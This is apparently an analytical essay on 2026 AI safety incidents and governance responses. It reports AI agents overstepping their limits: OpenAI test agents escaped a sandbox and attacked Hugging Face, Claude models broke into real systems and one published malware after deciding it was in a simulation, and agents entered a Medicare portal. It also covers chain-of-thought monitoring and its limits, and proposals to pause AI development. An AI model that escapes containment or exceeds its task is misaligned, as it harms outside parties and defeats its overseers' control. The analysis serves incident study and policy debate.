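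Other evidence suggests that the problem lay with the company. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag bad behaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors it had in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from this incident. This kind of monitoring also works only while models write down their plans.

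OpenAI reports that agents taking the test were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, which it already had. That reduction might still not have been enough, because a hundredth of 700 agents is seven, and a single agent started the message board that the attackers used.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Staff had identified the message board by 27 June, but OpenAI says that the leaders handling the outage a week later did not know about the board or what it meant. They fixed the security flaw they knew about and let testing resume. Better alignment research would not have fixed this failure to get information from the staff who had it to the leaders who needed it.

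The engineering is harder to judge. The agents escaped the sandbox through previously unknown flaws, so OpenAI could not have prevented the escape by installing an update. But the agents could reach the vulnerable service only because OpenAI had connected it to the sandbox, mainly so that they could install software. OpenAI removed the service from that environment after the attack, so a more tightly sealed sandbox was possible in July, though it would have been less convenient.

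| What was lacking | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Missing technique | Training that reliably keeps a persistent agent within the limits of its task |
| Technique in hand but unused | Chain-of-thought monitors, ChatGPT's standard instructions and a more tightly sealed sandbox |
| Absent rule or duty | A rule saying which warnings must stop a test, and who decides |

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

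Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar behaviour. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says that it checked 141,006 runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest was in April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of publication, and neither had noticed anything.

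The tests involved Irregular, an outside company that builds cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access, so unlike OpenAI's agents it did not have to break out to reach the internet. Three models behaved differently.

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in all four it continued.
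- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early on it had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped.

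Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic's description is reasonable for how the incidents began. Claude had instructions to attack and false information about where it was, and Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted targets would probably have prevented them.

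It is less convincing as a description of what Opus 4.7 did next. Anthropic says the model took the real company to be part of the exercise, but its detailed account gives that reasoning for only two of the four runs. A human tester who found real customer records would be expected to stop and ask. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in blaming the harness, since it sells the models, though it admits that Mythos 5 fell short and needs more training.

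The newest of the three models behaved best, but Anthropic warns against reading much into this, because the models faced different situations and nobody designed the incidents as a comparison.

Meta and Google had similar cases involving the same testing partner. When several developers rely on one supplier, a single mistake can affect all of them, and each may assume that somebody else has checked the isolation.

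| What was lacking | Misconfigured tests |
|---|---|
| Missing technique | Training that makes a model reliably notice when its targets are real, and stop |
| Technique in hand but unused | Checking for internet access before a test, and watching the logs while it runs |
| Absent rule or duty | A clear agreement on whether Anthropic or Irregular had to check the isolation |

### The Medicare portal

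In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government in September.

These dates point to two separate delays. The first, of at least a month before OpenAI knew, is mainly a monitoring problem. An OpenAI team had already seen forbidden internet access in late May, so a firmer response then might have prevented the Medicare incident too, if the agents used the same research systems. The second delay was between OpenAI finding out and telling the government, which needed no new technique. OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic took three days after identifying its incidents to contact the organisations its models had entered. OpenAI may have needed time to establish what its agents had done in Australia, but it could have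 given a preliminary warning first.

Ordinary data-breach law is poorly suited to such cases. Australia's main rules require the organisation that holds people's data to notify them of a breach. That organisation can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and the company whose agent got in may have the only record of it.

| What was lacking | Medicare portal |
|---|---|
| Missing technique | Training that reliably keeps agents out of systems they have no permission to enter |
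| Technique in hand but unused | Prompt searches of agents' records for contact with outside systems |
| Absent rule or duty | A short deadline for an AI developer to warn the owner of a system its agents have entered |

### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced repairs. Some are techniques, while others are rules about who must act and when.

| Company | Techniques | Institutions |
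|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Separate layers of isolation around risky tests; chain-of-thought monitors on all training and tests in which its most capable models use tools; automated attacks on its own defences; training that rewards agents for stopping at broken tasks and distrusting unauthorised instructions | Set levels of severity for escalating a warning; named teams that must respond; clear authority to stop a test or approve its restart; thresholds for intervening during training |
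| Anthropic | Wider monitoring of test records; better tools for investigating them; more training on the behaviour Mythos 5 showed | Stricter checks on testing partners; talks with METR about an outside review |

The companies had only planned some of this when they announced it. Both also paused some training. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) adds that Anthropic made organisational changes, but the entry is an AI-written summary and gives no details.

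OpenAI's most important new rule may be that when a monitor raises one of the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff had let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but that is no longer a sufficient reason after such an alert.

How well the rule works will depend on how accurate the monitors are. Suppose a company runs 50,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raises a serious alert for one in 1,000. Staff would then have 50 false alarms to check, which could take 25 hours at half an hour each. At one in 100, it would take 250 hours. People who deal with that many false alarms tend to start dismissing alerts, and the company would be under pressure to relax the rule.

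The new training is less certain to work than the new isolation. Engineers can test whether a sandbox blocks a known route to the internet, but they cannot test an agent in every situation where it might exceed its instructions. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because it still exceeded its instructions.

### What outside investigators could see

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agents' records, including their chains of thought, and METR praised its openness. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the removals did not hide anything important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The agreement excluded from their review the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

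METR's report is therefore good evidence about the agents' behaviour but much weaker evidence about the company's. OpenAI itself is the main source on the missed warnings. Even for the agents' behaviour, the investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. METR stands by its findings, but admits it considered during drafting and editing whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

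METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

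A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to OpenAI's terms and suggested that the law should force companies to accept outside investigators after any sufficiently serious incident. The reader's model was the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes, which does not need an airline's permission. An agency with similar powers over AI companies could have asked why nobody stopped the tests on 27 June, a question that METR's agreement did not cover.

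## Slowing or halting AI development

People's views on what AI safety lacks do not reliably predict whether they support slowing AI down. MIRI thinks the technical problem is the hardest part, but its first request is institutional, an international halt that would give researchers more time. Schneier and Sanders blame institutions for most of AI's harms but oppose pauses. A slowdown is worthwhile only if it can be enforced and people would use the extra time well.

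Proposals have become stricter. In March 2023 more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months (ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*). No large laboratory stopped. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, suggested pausing in response to test results instead of on a set date. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would stop certain work and notify its rivals, who would stop related work until adequate precautions were in place. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, counted over 50,000 signatories.

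MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty the following month. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have taken. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored site. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so the largest unmonitored cluster could do, in a year:

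16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³

It would need five years to reach the limit. People could go on using existing models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is less ambitious and suggests that countries might start with domestic rules rather than wait for an international deal.

### The record of restraint

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, has collected a long list of cases suggesting that technology can be stopped. Many people believe it cannot, and so think plans to slow or halt AI development are hopeless. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, and most ended without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons that would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempted treaty against them had failed. Edward Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful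 as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Such cases are hard to count. Maas thinks his list is too short, because a weapon that nobody built may be recorded only in a footnote or a secret file. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project would never have worked, when its sponsors actually dropped it because it was dangerous. It is equally easy to credit caution for ending a project that failed for other reasons. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were expensive as well as risky, and engineers might have cancelled them even if they had been safe. The list also doesn't give a success rate, since it leaves out the dangerous technologies that people went ahead and built.

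Maas does not claim that restraining AI development would be easy, or even wise. States often gave up projects that had one owner, little public support and no profitable product along the way, and AI has few of these features. Pi (2025), in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, goes further and calls the inevitability of human-level AI a narrative that can become self-fulfilling by closing off alternatives. She cites wide disagreement among experts about whether and when such AI will arrive, which shows that the forecasts are uncertain but not that anyone could stop the work.

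The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the opposing view in his "technology completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg compares the conjecture with the history of bans. Two of his examples are useful tests because the bans have largely held.

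Most countries condemned or banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned person since. Sandberg thinks the ban succeeded because very few people wanted the technology. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, which supports Sandberg's view by showing that one determined researcher was enough to break a similar taboo.

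Governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in October 1995, before any army had used them in battle. According to the Red Cross, nobody had banned a weapon that early since exploding bullets in 1868. The threat was real, because a Chinese firm was already offering such a laser for sale. But armies had many other ways to disable soldiers, and they have since developed lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

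Neither case refutes the conjecture. Engineers can build a blinding laser, and scientists could probably clone a person with enough effort, so people have held back more from using these capabilities than from obtaining them. That kind of restraint is less reassuring for superintelligence, which MIRI thinks could be lethal as soon as somebody runs it in a laboratory. But the conjecture doesn't specify when a technology will arrive, so it would still be true if superintelligence came in 2080 instead of 2030, and researchers would have fifty more years to prepare.

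Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, and when a single body makes and enforces the decision. Training the most advanced AI models requires equipment of this kind. It is far from meeting the second condition, because companies expect to earn fortunes from it. It partly meets the third, because only a few companies do it, but at least two rival governments would have to agree to a ban.

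### The pledges and pauses of 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge therefore no longer applies in a close race, when companies are most tempted to take risks.

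By July many of the people building AI wanted a way out of that race. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories of the letter "Pacing the Frontier" included chief executives and chief scientists. The letter said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune (2026)). It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that slowing down alone would put any company at a disadvantage.

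The government already had some power to delay access to models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended access to two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions limited who could use the models but did not stop either company from training new ones.

The agent incidents then led both companies to pause some work. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

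In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models are good subjects and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

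He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would require the US government to exempt them from antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and that the company could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely made it look bad.

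OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

President Trump rejected the slowdown within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible. The Chinese reaction was also hostile. The state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). That charge was easy to make because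 Amodei's essay proposing the slowdown also supported tighter limits on chip exports to China (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but announced some unilateral limits. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it to make future models more capable. Smaller-scale internal research continued during the delay (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Amodei asked Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let regulators block training or release when a model's safeguards are inadequate for its abilities.

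The effect on progress depends heavily on the length of the wait. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. If that gap is typical, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research for about 30 per cent of the time before the next release. A 60-day wait would be longer than the gap, so researchers would always be working with an older model. Either rule would slow progress by less than the share of time it keeps the newest model out of use, because the older model is still useful.

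OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. The proposal would limit how far superintelligence can exceed people and require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score is better. The score depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so companies would need a common test to make their scores comparable.

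| Commitment | What it binds anyone to do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy, February | Pause in some cases, if it is well ahead of rivals | Anthropic |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Nothing | Nobody |
| Training pauses, August and September | Stop the affected work until the company is satisfied | Each company |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic and OpenAI must let outsiders inspect their work | Evaluators can publish findings but cannot stop training |
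| White House accord, September | Controls, an auditor and a board committee, but no limit on pace | No court |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait, November | Start one training run later, and keep new models out of capability research for two weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence, November | Publish its perplexity scores over time | OpenAI |

The accord's signatories have now set deadlines. On 3 December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

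Commentators doubt how much the companies' promises mean in practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that evaluators have not received the full access promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. Anthropic's share prospectus in October had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, as a warning to investors. The prospectus is still some evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement there would carry legal risk.

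Congress could make some of this binding. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely. As of early December, however, no American law limited how fast a company could improve its models.

### Counting the chips

To verify an international limit on AI training, inspectors would start by counting the chips. This is easiest at the factory, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Inspectors could record each new chip's serial number at TSMC's factories and at China's own.

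Chips already sold are harder to find. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Because the estimate is so uncertain, an inspector could not be sure of having found nearly all of them.

A chip can help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away:

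300,000 km per second × 0.002 seconds ÷ 2 = 300 km

An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying its secret key to another machine. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. The basic technique therefore exists, but there is still no chip whose key a determined government cannot extract, and no rule requiring owners to use the software. The defence bill that Congress was negotiating in December 2026 may require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad.

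### Confirming what a data centre runs

The number of chips in a data centre does not show what they are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a way to check. During training, each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from the model's numerical weights that does not reveal them. The operator would also keep a log of the data and code. Inspectors would later rerun randomly chosen parts of the training recorded in the log and see whether the fingerprints matched.

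This can work without repeating the whole job. If an operator has falsified 5 per cent of the entries and inspectors check 60 at random, the chance that they find at least one false entry is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

To protect secrets, the inspectors could use a sealed computer that both sides trust and that reports only whether the results match.

Some of this checking already works. Two honest runs of the same model can give slightly different answers because of rounding in the chips. Adam Karvonen and his colleagues showed in 2025 that checkers can allow for this by holding the model's random choices fixed. From about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), they could reliably tell whether a provider had secretly used a cheaper, compressed version of a model. But they were checking answers from a finished model they already had, which is easier than checking the training of a secret one.

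The hardware for verifying a treaty is less ready. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, an owner could also fake the proof that an Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode. Companies designed these protections mainly against remote hackers, whereas a government cheating on a treaty would have the machines in its own buildings. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and his colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks, including devices attached to the chips, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. They think the layers could eventually give states real confidence that others are complying, but many of the devices have yet to be built or tested against a serious attacker.

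A waiting period like Anthropic's has another difficulty: it depends on the purpose of an experiment. The same calculation might make a model safer, more capable, or both, and a fingerprint can't show which the researchers intended. Someone inside the company would have to judge their intent, which is a good reason to have embedded evaluators.

Keep the Future Human, an essay that argues against building superintelligence, proposes building more of the control into the hardware. Large clusters would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep running. Older chips would need software updates, and the long-term version would need new chip designs, so the proposal requires research as well as policy.

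### Finding undeclared sites

Very large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 H100 chips draws about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The research group Epoch AI has used satellite images and building permits to track the largest data centres since 2025.

A site with 1,000 H100s draws only about 1.4 megawatts, as much as many ordinary factories and office buildings. It could still reach the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about a month. An operator could also spread the chips over several buildings. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters, small by the standards of the leading laboratories, on computers spread over three continents.

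No known sensor can find a site of this size from abroad, because computers produce no signal like the tremor from a nuclear test. Inspectors would have to rely on chip counts at the factory, spies and whistleblowers. Verification is therefore best at catching the largest projects, which are also the most dangerous as long as advanced AI needs enormous clusters.

### The cost of waiting

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he gives this as one reason not to stop AI development. A slowdown would delay any cures that AI might bring. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would cost 6 million lives. There are about 8 billion people, so counting only those alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than:

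6 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.075%

That threshold is very low for anyone who takes MIRI's argument seriously. For Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the true risk of catastrophic misalignment may be zero, the delay might bring no benefit. The calculation also assumes that researchers would use the year well. MIRI doubts this, so it wants a halt with no fixed end.

### Who would gain power

Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the race is dangerous but objects to letting its leader set the pace. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay. A limit on progress could protect that lead, and an antitrust exemption would let the largest companies negotiate the terms together. Legislation would give the power to set the pace to people the public can vote out, though Amodei's plan for legislation could still favour companies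 that can afford audits and long delays.

An international halt would give great power to whoever ran the inspections. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work (Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*). They had an obvious interest in saying so. The worry about inspectors' power is much weaker while training needs thousands of specialized chips, because a treaty could cover only large clusters and leave most people's computers uninspected.

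### Training with fewer chips

That condition may not last. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, developers would need about three years to match GPT-4 with a twentieth of the computing power, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training. Such research is much harder to police than a data centre, because a few people can do some of it with a small number of chips. Sandberg's history suggests that bans work badly on anything small, cheap and easy to hide. Much of the past efficiency gain probably depended on large experiments, which a halt would stop, so progress might slow even if the ban were imperfect. If progress didn't slow, the limit would also have to halve every eight months. After ten years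 the limit would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations, which a single H100 can do in less than a day.

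## Whether the historical cases carry over to AI

Past cases are a guide to AI only if it resembles the earlier dangers in the ways that mattered. In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, takes the optimistic view. For a long time, people made technologies safe by finding the cause of each disaster and fixing it. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals, and early X-ray machines had no shielding, so many technicians lost hands to radiation damage. Crawford calls this method reliable, except that "people had to die" first.

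During the twentieth century, people did more to prevent technological disasters before they happened. Companies began testing drugs before selling them, and self-driving cars have had far more testing than the first cars did. In 1974 genetic engineers stopped some experiments for about eight months, until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California. Crawford thinks early testing of AI continues this trend. He argues that people who might die of cholera any week worried less about new machines, and that now that life is safer, it is rational to expect new technology to be safer too.

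### How flying became safe

Commercial flying is the best-documented example. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measures deaths per boarding, the chance that a passenger will die on a flight. The MIT News article *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* lists his results.

| Period | One death per |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
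| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Airline passengers' risk of death fell 39-fold in about 48 years, halving roughly every nine years. Airlines now carry about 5 billion passengers a year. If the risk were still what it was in the 1970s, about 14,000 of them would die each year, compared with about 365 at the latest rate. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports 394 deaths on board in 2025.

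Barnett credits both techniques and institutions, including collision-avoidance systems, pilot training, and the American agencies that regulate airlines and investigate crashes. Investigations often led to better techniques. In 1953 and 1954, three Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until the metal failed, and the manufacturer then strengthened the cabin against fatigue. Nielsen originally repeated the popular story that square windows caused the crashes, but later corrected it.

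As crashes became rare, airlines had to learn from smaller mistakes. Staff report errors anonymously, and analysts search the combined data for patterns that might lead to an accident. James Higgins, writing for the University of North Dakota (2025), recommends this system as a model for AI and puts a passenger's risk of dying on an American airline below 1 in 98 million. Murphy, an airline pilot, thinks that companies began to share so much information once the regulator relied less on punishment, and that no regulation could have forced them to. ALPA's *How the U.S. airline industry drastically improved air travel safety* also credits stricter requirements for co-pilots, who before 2010 could qualify with as few as 190 hours of flying. ALPA, a pilots' union, has an interest in rules that limit who can compete for its members' jobs.

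Airlines around the world buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers, yet a passenger in Barnett's least safe group of countries was 36.5 times as likely to die as one in the safest group. This suggests that good aircraft are not enough, though poorer countries also tend to have worse runways and older planes. Good investigations are not enough either. IATA found that governments completed only 63 per cent of the reports they owed on accidents from 2019 to 2023. Africa had the lowest completion rate and the highest accident rate, but Russia and its neighbours had the second-highest accident rate despite completing the largest share of their reports.

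### Can institutions keep up?

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, argues that AI will be harder to make safe than aviation was. He notes that airlines took fifty years to cut deaths per kilometre about 100-fold, while AI might go from the equivalent of a bicycle to a spaceship in ten years. Airlines could also measure success by whether the plane landed safely. A general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can, so AI safety does badly on Sarewitz and Nelson's rule that people must be able to judge a fix by criteria few of them dispute.

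The earlier cases support him on speed.

| Danger | People recognised it | Remedy | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions in north-eastern coal mines | By 1812 | Government inspectors, 1850 | 38 |
| Acid gas from British soda works | Early 1820s | Alkali Act, 1863 | About 40 |
| CFCs and the ozone layer | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 |
| | | End of CFC use in richer countries, 1996 | 22 |

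Anthropic's releases of September and November 2026 came 48 days apart. At that pace, the company would release about 100 models in the 13 years that governments took to agree on CFCs. Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months would imply, over the same 13 years, a fall by a factor of:

2^(156 / 8) ≈ 740,000

The trend is unlikely to last that long, and cheaper computing does not necessarily mean greater danger. But even a few more years of the trend could make a slowly negotiated rule obsolete. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, which would leave institutions even less time.

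Most of the delay in the earlier cases came before anybody with power decided to act. Soda works met the legal limit within about a year of their first inspections. After decades of argument, Hamburg opened its filters within a year of the 1892 epidemic. In 2026 the White House accord came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Institutions can evidently move fast when they are frightened, though a voluntary accord is much easier to produce than a law. They can also prepare to act quickly. The Montreal Protocol let its members speed up the cuts without ratifying a new treaty, and an AI law could give a regulator similar powers. Masoud Makrehchi, a computer engineer, goes further and says that AI governance must operate at "software speed" (Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*).

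Safeguards don't have to improve as fast as AI does, provided they start with enough margin. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to control it. They note that a widening gap does not prove that control has failed, and that a steady one may already be unsafe. There is no agreed unit for measuring either AI's capabilities or people's control, so nobody can yet say how much margin is left.

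Techniques can be slow to spread too. Barak's example is MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it by 1996 and had practical attacks by 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

### When the first failure may be the last

Higgins reports in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents. The industry could learn from those deaths because no crash threatened the rest of humanity. MIRI argues that a failure on the first critical try with superintelligence may leave no one alive to investigate it.

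Sienicki and Sienicki ask for more evidence than is usually offered for this argument. They say anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how a disaster would start, why nobody could stop it, and why scattered populations would not survive and adapt. Evidence for one step does not establish the others. But they also describe how people could gradually and permanently lose influence as they hand more decisions to AI. This could happen without any single accident to investigate.

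A better reply is that AI developers can learn from near misses, as aviation does. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and OpenAI changed its procedures because of it. If there are many such failures, developers can learn a lot before an irreversible one. But a near miss in aviation usually involves the same kind of aircraft and crew as a later crash would, while a future AI may differ from today's models in the abilities that matter. MIRI expects the warnings to mislead for this reason.

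People can sometimes answer a dangerous question without running the experiment. In 1946 physicists investigated whether a hydrogen bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and kill almost everything on Earth, and correctly concluded that it could not. In 1954 the designers of a bomb tested at Bikini Atoll misjudged how its lithium would react. Nielsen says he is glad the mistake was about the lithium and not the nitrogen. Both groups had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, but one still made a deadly mistake. MIRI thinks AI researchers have no comparable theory.

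### A danger that can resist its safeguards

The smallpox virus could not respond strategically to vaccination, but some past dangers did adapt to the measures against them. Mosquitoes evolved resistance to the insecticide used against malaria, and Chinese foam makers went back to banned CFC-11 when they expected nobody to notice. Aviation has also faced deliberate attacks. Barnett's figures include them, so the 39-fold improvement came despite hijackings and bombings. But new methods of attack keep appearing. IATA reports that incidents of GPS spoofing, in which false signals give an aircraft the wrong position, rose by 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

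Institutions therefore have a lot of experience with opponents who cheat. But those opponents were about as clever as the inspectors, and a superintelligence would be much cleverer. Developers also plan to use AI for much of the inspection.

Barak answers that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, North Korea could perhaps have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are stronger. He expects the same with superintelligence, as long as the aligned systems have more computing power than the misaligned ones. He also puts more weight on detecting misuse than on having models refuse harmful requests. An attacker needs only one request to get past a model's refusals, but has to escape notice on every request if somebody is watching for suspicious use.

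This reply assumes that most of the systems are aligned. Suppose there are ten of equal power, each with a one-in-ten chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, the probability that six or more are misaligned is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten share a training method, and a hidden fault in it would misalign them all, the probability is 1 in 10. Barak concedes that a single superintelligence intent on destroying humanity would succeed, and that nobody yet knows how to make AI follow its rules reliably when adversaries supply some of its input. A balance of power would therefore still need the technique that MIRI says is missing. One reader of his blog added that the number of people one malicious person can kill seems to have risen with technology, and asked why superintelligence would not speed up this trend.

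### Dangers that people survived

History also gives a biased sample, because nobody is left to write about a danger that kills everyone. Suppose a civilisation invents 20 dangerous technologies, each with a 10 per cent chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving all of them is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

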